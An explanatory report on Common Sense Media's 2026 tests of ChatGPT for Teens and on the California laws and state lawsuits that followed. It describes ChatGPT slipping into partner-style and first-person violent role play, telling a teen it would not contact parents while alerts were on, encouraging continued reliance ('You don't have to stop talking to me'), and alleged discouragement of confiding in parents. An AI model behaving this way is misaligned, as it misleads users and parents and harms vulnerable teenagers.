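Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT in two periods and published its results on 7 October 2026. From 13 July to 17 August, it used paid accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and to 17-year-olds without one. From 25 August to 28 September, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts with ChatGPT for Teens switched on, and added free accounts and other ages. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half in each period.

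The most important part of the test used 390 prompts about mental health. Beforehand, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing ChatGPT's replies. A panel of four experts also judged the quality of the replies, though Common Sense Media didn't calculate how far its reviewers agreed.

The test shows how ChatGPT behaved in September more clearly than it shows what the teenage version changed, because OpenAI also changed the models behind ChatGPT over the summer. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects. It could have done so by sending the crisis prompts to adult accounts in both periods. If the replies to adults had changed in the same way, the new models would have been the likelier cause.

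ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. Common Sense Media says its funders have no control over the results. OpenAI saw a draft of the report and could correct facts but not the rating. The funding is a reason to suspect leniency, but the report shows little sign of it. Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's use of technology, so it has some interest in a finding that attracts attention.

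### What "unacceptable risk" means

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, told KQED that teenagers shouldn't use it for now (*ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*, 2026).

The rating depends heavily on how bad a failure could be. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the organisation combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and doesn't let good results in one area make up for life-or-death failures in another. A product is rated "unacceptable" if a severe harm occurs even infrequently, and "high" risk even if such a harm is unlikely. The organisation expects a chatbot to detect at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures, because a single miss can be fatal.

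ChatGPT scored below 95 per cent in three of the five areas of severe harm: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. In these areas, it fell short in referring teenagers to help. Common Sense Media did not find that ChatGPT directly facilitated suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

Common Sense Media says the new combined rating represents the same level of risk as its 2025 ratings, which were "high risk" overall in October and "unacceptable risk" for mental health support in November. In the November research, it also judged Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental health support (Common Sense Media, 2025), so a teenager who switched from ChatGPT to another leading chatbot would not necessarily be safer. Siegel wants parents to find other kinds of support, but some teenagers don't have a parent who will do that.

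### What held up

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, before and after the launch. It also generally refused to give methods of self-harm, plans for restricting food, or advice on concealing self-harm. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked for help hiding signs of an eating disorder from her mother, ChatGPT declined, recognised symptoms of physical danger and told her to see a doctor. The clinical reviewers judged much of its writing about mental health to be sound, and in some areas better than in July.

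These results look much better than those of an earlier test. ABC News reported that researchers from another watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers in 2025 and got detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury, usually after a warning. The two groups used different prompts, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large and consistent with OpenAI's own tests.

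The limits on role play had gaps, though. ChatGPT turned down open declarations of romance, but when a tester asked whether it was cheating on her, it answered as a partner would. In another test, it said it would keep a shooting scene non-graphic and then narrated it in the first person. The Under-18 Principles forbid first-person violent role play whether or not it is graphic.

### The missed crisis referrals

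The test found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals. The figures below show what percentage of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts contained each kind of help, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent.

| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis helpline | 33 | 23 |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68 | 58 |
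| A general medical resource | 46 | 37 |
| At least one of the three above | 77 | 74 |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88 | 78 |

After the launch, 26 per cent of the replies, about 52 of the 201, made no referral, meaning they named no helpline, professional or medical resource. Common Sense Media didn't count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a referral. Since 94 per cent of the replies gave that advice, at most about 12 of the 201 failed to direct the teenager to anyone.

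Advice to tell an adult may be enough for a teenager with a kind relative nearby, but it does much less for one who is afraid of both parents or whose family is asleep. The psychiatrists had already decided that each of these prompts called for more than that, so the misses are failures by a clinical standard. But the headline might wrongly lead readers to think that ChatGPT gave one teenager in four no suggestion of human help at all.

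Results also varied widely between subjects. On suicide and self-harm, the subject closest to the Raine case, ChatGPT provided at least one of the three resources in 88 per cent of cases both before and after the launch, well short of 95 per cent. The share of these replies that named a helpline fell from 88 to 77 per cent.

Most of the decline in helplines came from ChatGPT's replies about other conditions. The share of replies that named a helpline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression and from 64 to 32 per cent for psychosis, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for drugs and alcohol. No reply about eating disorders named a helpline in either period, though more of them offered some kind of resource after the launch. Such large swings in both directions look more like side effects of a new model or new instructions than a considered policy.

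The overall fall from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in helplines is more likely to be real. It may have happened because ChatGPT's replies had become about half as long, which left less room for resources. DistressBench also found that longer replies tended to meet more of the clinicians' criteria. But the American crisis line's number has only three digits and would fit in a very short reply.

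The shorter replies were also harder to read. On the same prompts, the reading level rose from roughly that of an American eighth-grader, who is 13 or 14, to almost that of a tenth-grader. Some replies used clinical terms that a frightened 13-year-old might not understand.

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. The share of its replies to the 201 prompts that contained at least one question fell from nearly all to 13 per cent. The earlier questions often checked for immediate danger, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Clinicians ask such questions to judge how urgent a situation is. ChatGPT still invited teenagers to continue the conversation, which gives some support to the Raines' complaint that OpenAI designs it to keep people talking. In one long conversation about psychosis, it interrupted with a request to compare two versions of its answer.

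OpenAI can't solve this by adding a helpline to every reply, because a teenager who sees the number after every question about concentrating in class may stop noticing it. The experts judged that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one.

OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger dataset shows an increase in helplines displayed to users under 18 during the test period. Both findings could be true, because the number of displays would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, if OpenAI identified more of them as minors, or if ChatGPT showed helplines to more people who didn't need one. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing the share of conversations needing a referral that got one, before and after the launch.

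### The alerts that never came

To find out what triggers a parental alert, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four fictional teenagers, aged 13 to 17, who were at risk from suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but no alert reached the parent accounts.

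The accounts that Common Sense Media had used for weeks produced four alerts. Before the launch, a tester sent 990 prompts from one account and got two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, 450 prompts from another account led to two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subject. Later conversations on those subjects led to no more alerts. The two post-launch alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old.

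OpenAI told the Associated Press that the findings were inaccurate because most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. An account has to be linked for about three hours before alerts can start, and OpenAI added this to its help page only after seeing the draft. Common Sense Media checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group.

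If the longer-linked accounts also had explicit conversations after the three hours were up, the delay can't explain the whole result. The dispute is also partly factual, because OpenAI's records should show when each link became active and whether a reviewer saw the conversation. OpenAI's objection applies only to the alerts, not to the findings about crisis referrals, age or friendly talk.

Common Sense Media thinks alerts depend more on an account's history than on the seriousness of what a teenager writes. The evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits a system that rarely sends alerts to anyone. The two older accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource, or about one in 200. If every such prompt had that chance of causing an alert, twelve new accounts with 30 such prompts each would produce about two alerts on average, with roughly a one-in-six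 chance of producing none. Under either explanation, a parent can't count on being alerted to a teenager's first disclosure.

One of the fictional teenagers lives with an abusive father and writes that she would be in danger if ChatGPT contacted him. A careful reviewer might have withheld that alert, but the other three conversations gave less reason to withhold one. On another account, ChatGPT told a teenager that it wouldn't contact parents, although alerts were switched on. A different tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to delete the disclosures from its memory. ChatGPT deleted them but still suggested talking to an adult.

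Common Sense Media points out that some mental health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. It accepts that a much larger service like ChatGPT may need to work differently. Phoning a parent after every alarm would also produce more false alarms, but that doesn't justify sending no alert after an hour of explicit conversation.

### The accounts that stayed adult

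For the age test, Common Sense Media used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as younger teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and outside school hours. They wrote about puberty, middle-school homework, summer camps and needing rides from their parents, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A parent who saw such a reply could easily think the teenage protections were on.

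OpenAI replies that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the seven-day test can't show whether these accounts would eventually have switched. OpenAI also says users get some added protection while they wait, but the testers saw no change in the safeguards in the first week.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI also disagree about what age prediction is for. Common Sense Media expects it to protect a child as soon as the child gives an age of 13, while OpenAI designed it to judge the account reliably, even if that takes longer. More testing can't settle whether speed or reliability matters more, but it could show how many teenagers go without full protection before OpenAI reaches a judgment.

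Testers saw no adverts on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, although ChatGPT often recommended products with prices and links to shops. Common Sense Media says OpenAI's promise not to advertise to teenagers appears only in help articles, not in its legal documents.

### Still talking like a friend

Before and after the launch, Common Sense Media sent 168 prompts about relationships and everyday life to accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most answers had the same substance in both periods, and several had almost the same wording. ChatGPT named a favourite colour, described things it enjoyed doing with people, and agreed to talk all night, while noting that sleep is important. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it took their concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

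ChatGPT also reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from a stranger or a brother, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. Neither Fried nor the Associated Press reported a specific reply from OpenAI to this finding.

Some of these examples are more serious than others. Common Sense Media objects even to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me", because they imply that ChatGPT has a mind. But a reply without them could seem cold to a teenager who has just admitted to hurting herself, and clinicians have warned that people in crisis may feel abandoned if a chatbot withdraws. How much warmth a chatbot should show depends on what the rule is for. Matthew Raine would probably side with Common Sense Media, since he calls simulated empathy a deception.

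The reply about not having to stop is harder to defend. The teenager had raised a worry about depending on ChatGPT, and the reply made that worry easier to dismiss. According to OpenAI's summary of its rules, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence. Even if the reply doesn't break the rules as written, it works against their aim.

The break reminders did little to limit long use. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than time spent in the app. Quiet Hours blocked access, but a teenager could get around them by changing the device's time zone.

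### Since October

No retest of ChatGPT for Teens appears to be public as of early December 2026, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced fixes for the main failures. It has, however, changed the surrounding rules and models. On 29 October, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation. The rates that Common Sense Media measured in September may therefore now be too high or too low.

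OpenAI has also begun to publish its own tests for users under 18 in its system cards. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods and services, and include the September tests in which GPT-6 Astra improved on self-harm. Torney and Radesky had welcomed the plan to publish them, and Common Sense Media gave OpenAI credit for it.

But OpenAI describes these as tests of how its models handle difficult, sensitive content, where ChatGPT already did well in the outside test. They don't measure whether an alert reaches a parent or how long a 13-year-old with an adult account waits for protection. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long it should take, and to give outside researchers access for testing before and after each release.

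## Company promises or legal duties?

No law required OpenAI to make most of the changes it announced after the Raines sued, so it could weaken or withdraw them. It has already softened its promise to treat users as minors whenever it is unsure of their age.

In October 2025, Altman promised adults erotica and a friendlier chatbot. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the announcement proved that AI companies "will never regulate themselves" (California Assembly Democrats, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). OpenAI now says it wants legal safeguards too, as long as teenagers keep access to tools that help them learn. Trade groups worry about rules that are too detailed and too costly to follow.

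In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that turns many of OpenAI's promises into legal duties, though most of those duties don't take effect until July 2027.

### SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a chatbot that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT would be hard to exclude because it remembers users and still talks to teenagers much like a friend.

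Companies must publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

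OpenAI praised the law when Newsom signed it, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. The company probably had little to change, since ChatGPT already made crisis referrals and showed break reminders. The law's extra duties towards minors did not cover teenagers who had registered as adults, unless the company knew their real age.

From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made, which the office will publish, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Like OpenAI's own figures on helplines, this count won't show what share of people in danger got a referral.

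Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1064, was much stricter. As introduced, it would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The narrower version that reached Newsom would still have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

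Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, hours after he signed SB 243. He wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally keep minors from using chatbots at all. The bill's wording gave him some reason to think so, because OpenAI admits that its safeguards can fail, and a strict court might therefore find any chatbot "foreseeably capable" of a harmful answer. But the veto left California with the weaker of the two bills, and Newsom promised to work on a new one the following year.

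### OpenAI moves from opposition to support

In November 2025 OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint, which recommended age estimation, protective defaults and parental controls to AI companies and lawmakers but did not legally bind anyone to adopt them.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, had each proposed a California ballot measure on children and AI. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written. The measure would have required age checks and parental controls, banned advertising aimed at children, and made companies prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance.

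A coalition of child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups criticised both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. Some opponents of regulation also preferred the legislature, including California's chamber of commerce, which wrote in April that everyone affected could take part there (CalChamber, 2026). The groups had a good practical argument. California's legislature usually can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it, so a mistake about how chatbots affect teenagers could have been difficult to correct.

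OpenAI and Common Sense Media abandoned the measure. By July, legislators were building on its framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Both proposed protective defaults that only a parent could change, liability for harmful outputs, incident reports and independent audits. On 30 August, Senator Steve Padilla, the lead author of SB 1119, had AB 2023 moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026), so it never became law. SB 1119 passed the next day with four votes against it in the Assembly and none in the Senate. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

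OpenAI publicly backed SB 1119 on the day it passed. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) presented its support as a continuation of the company's existing work for teenagers. But Altman had tried to speak to Newsom about the bill the week before, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety*. That Friday, legislators amended the bill and narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. It is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments, and a person familiar with the matter denied that he and Newsom had spoken directly that week.

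OpenAI's letter of support is dated 28 August, the same day as those amendments, so the company may have waited to see the final terms. In the letter, OpenAI (2026) lists provisions it supports, including age checks, independent audits and tools for parents, but doesn't mention families' right to sue or the default time limits. OpenAI still endorsed the whole bill, a considerable change from its opposition to AB 1064 a year earlier.

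### What Adam's Law requires

SB 1119 is also known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. His parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The table compares what ChatGPT does now with the main duties in SB 1119's final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Duty | What ChatGPT already does | What OpenAI may have to change |
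|---|---|---|
| Determine each user's age, or give everyone the protections for children | Asks for an age and predicts it from behaviour | Use age signals from devices, and perhaps stricter checks for people who use a browser |
| Assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot | Publishes some tests of its models for users under 18 | Assess the whole product, including risks to privacy and emotional health |
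| Refer children in crisis to a suitable service | Trains its models to do so and offers one-click helplines | Make referrals more reliable |
| If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline | Offers both | Tell the child when it alerts the parent |
| Switch off memory by default | Leaves memory on in most places | Switch it off for under-16s, and add safeguards if it stays on for those aged 16 and 17 |
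| Limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day by default | Offers break reminders and optional quiet hours | Introduce both limits |
| Take reasonable measures against romance, excessive flattery, claims of emotion and encouraging emotional reliance | Covers most of this in the Under-18 Principles | Get the models to follow the rules more consistently |
| Have an independent auditor check compliance every two years | Consults outside experts | Commission audits and publish summaries |

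The time limits would change teenagers' use of ChatGPT most. Only a parent can alter the defaults, which stay in place if no parent has linked an account. A teenager can now escape a parent's settings by unlinking the parent's account, but under the new law unlinking should restore the strict settings. This would largely meet the Raines' objection that controls help only families who find them. By his parents' figures, a two-hour limit would have cut Adam's daily use by almost half if OpenAI had treated him as a minor.

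The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Companies can apparently leave memory on by default for them if effective controls keep safeguards from weakening, including by stopping the chatbot from using memory to reinforce earlier conversations on risky topics. Adam was 16, so his memory feature might have stayed on under the law. OpenAI argues that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns. The law doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory, so OpenAI should be able to keep using safety summaries for teenagers of any age.

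When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the law lets companies choose between alerting a linked parent and giving the child direct access to a helpline, even if the danger is imminent. Companies are required to try to notify a parent only once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, incorrectly wrote that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat.

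If a company alerts a parent, it must tell the child. It doesn't have to send an alert that could put the child at risk of serious harm. OpenAI may therefore need a rule for cases where the linked parent is the source of the danger.

Age checks could be harder for OpenAI. When a device can't supply an age, such as when someone uses a browser, companies must follow a standard that California's attorney general is still writing. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft rejects a stated age as proof but permits facial analysis, government identification and certain cryptographic checks. They don't list predicting age from a person's habits among the permitted methods. The final rules are due by the end of 2026.

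On 1 January 2027 the law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, but their replacements don't start until 1 July. In between, California's companion chatbot rules don't appear to require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit material, though other laws may apply. The duty to refer suicidal users of any age to a crisis service continues throughout.

### Penalties, audits and late concessions

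Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over failures in crisis referrals, default settings and several other protections. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

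Companies must also let outsiders report incidents involving risks to children, and the attorney general must set up a separate public complaints system by 2028.

The first audit isn't due until 1 January 2029, almost four years after Adam died. After that, a company needs an extra audit before a major change only if its own risk assessment finds an increased risk to children. A company that underestimates the risk could avoid this extra audit. Rules on auditors' independence depend partly on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect, but the audit dates are the same either way.

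The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general will get a fuller summary and can request the report itself, but must keep it confidential. So parents may learn that OpenAI has an alert procedure but not how often it fails.

Legislators had proposed tougher terms in June. Companies would have had to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, which covered many more situations than an imminent threat of suicide. The June version also required annual audits, gave qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, and let families seek punitive damages. None of these terms survived. Researchers' access may be the biggest loss, because outsiders currently have to test ChatGPT with invented teenagers.

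Another change may help families. The June version would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. This would have protected teenagers' privacy, but it could have destroyed the evidence in a case like Adam's. The final law instead requires companies to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years once they have issued a crisis notice or know of serious harm.

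### The case against strict rules

Adam's Law partly follows the proposal by Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, since it relies first on the age that parents enter when they set up a device. But an adult who uses ChatGPT in a browser may still have to submit a selfie or an identity document to avoid the limits for children, the burden Ambrose wanted to prevent.

Another objection is that the law could lead companies to ban teenagers. Companies that exclude minors avoid nearly all of the duties, so a small company may find a ban cheaper than building parental controls and writing risk assessments. The American Innovators Network told legislators that the bill would cost startups disproportionately. Legislators responded by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032, but not from the other main duties. If several companies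 ban minors, some teenagers will probably lie about their age and get the adult version, with weaker protection than before.

The time limits are the easiest part to criticise because they apply equally to revision for a chemistry exam and a night of confiding in ChatGPT. A student who spends two hours on homework may have no time left if she is in distress that evening, and the law contains no express exception for a conversation about suicide. The limit could therefore end the kind of conversation that OpenAI has chosen not to cut off.

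OpenAI could reduce this danger by keeping a crisis helpline available after the limit, and parents who link their accounts can raise the limit. But a teenager who is afraid of her parents may have no one willing to raise it. A better rule would let a crisis conversation continue until the user had reached another person, although some teenagers would soon learn to fake a crisis to get more time.

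Legislators could also make poor methods hard to change. Nobody appears to have tested whether limiting use to one hour at a time is safer than limiting it to 45 minutes or two hours. The law requires companies to test whether families can find and use the safety features it mandates, but not whether the time limits reduce harm. Fear of lawsuits could also encourage measures that look safe but don't help users. OpenAI might make ChatGPT add a helpline to every reply, or avoid encouraging emotional reliance so strictly that a distressed teenager feels rejected.

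Apart from the time limits and other defaults, the law is less open to these objections. It generally requires "reasonable measures" and doesn't prescribe the wording of replies, so OpenAI could still change its training, use a better classifier or route conversations to another model. OpenAI's own rules already forbid much of what the law targets, including romantic talk with teenagers, so the law would mainly give prosecutors and families a way to act when the company doesn't make reasonable efforts to enforce those rules.

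A requirement to assess risks before each major update could delay improvements as well as mistakes. A long assessment could have delayed the June 2026 update that made GPT-5.5 Instant safer on self-harm. But OpenAI already tests its models before release, and the law lets it use one assessment for several comparable chatbots, so the added delay should be modest unless the company finds a problem.

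### The lawsuits of October 2026

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, five weeks after Newsom signed Adam's Law. They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states coordinated their complaints, but each filed in its own courts.

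They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it imitate compassion to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then coached some people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it but at times discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends. This resembles the Raines' account of Adam's conversations. Adam's Law will require reasonable measures to avoid discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or another appropriate adult.

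The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety and point out that users can easily get around some of its guardrails. The states also object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

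This approach avoids some of the difficulty in the Raine case, where OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. States can generally challenge a misleading claim under consumer protection law without proving that it led to a particular death. New safeguards can therefore also create legal risks for OpenAI. O'Leary wrote in August that the teenage protections are "part of the baseline experience, not optional settings that users can turn off". A state could compare that statement with Common Sense Media's tests, in which testers posing as 13-year-olds kept the adult version.

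Florida had already attacked the newer safeguards in June. The Florida Attorney General (2026) cites OpenAI's parental controls page in the opening paragraph of the complaint and responds, "Not so." According to KRDO, Florida objects that OpenAI doesn't require a child's account to be linked to a parent's. Adam's Law won't require linking either, but it will keep the strict defaults in place for children without a linked parent.

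OpenAI told the eight states in reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and promised to keep working with experts. It also said it wanted industry-wide policies. Having more safeguards than competitors counts in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't address the charge that the company overstated how well its own work.

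Families and individual users filed further suits in San Francisco that week. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient and that developing minds aren't equipped for a product designed to maximise engagement. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems. If so, OpenAI couldn't use the argument it makes about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts.

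Tech Justice Law's announcement doesn't give the date of Mathias's death or the version of ChatGPT he used, so it is hard to tell whether the case concerns the old safeguards, the new ones or both. The group also announced two other suits, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, which allege that months of conversations led to psychosis. Adam's Law covers only children, so it offers little to adults in that position.

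Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, also rejects OpenAI's argument about access. He accepts that AI will help cure cancer and make people more productive, but says none of this happens in a chat with a 15-year-old. OpenAI would point out that, by its count, nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. But those categories cover almost any ordinary use, and the same teenagers may also confide in ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show whether they need a chatbot that can serve both purposes.
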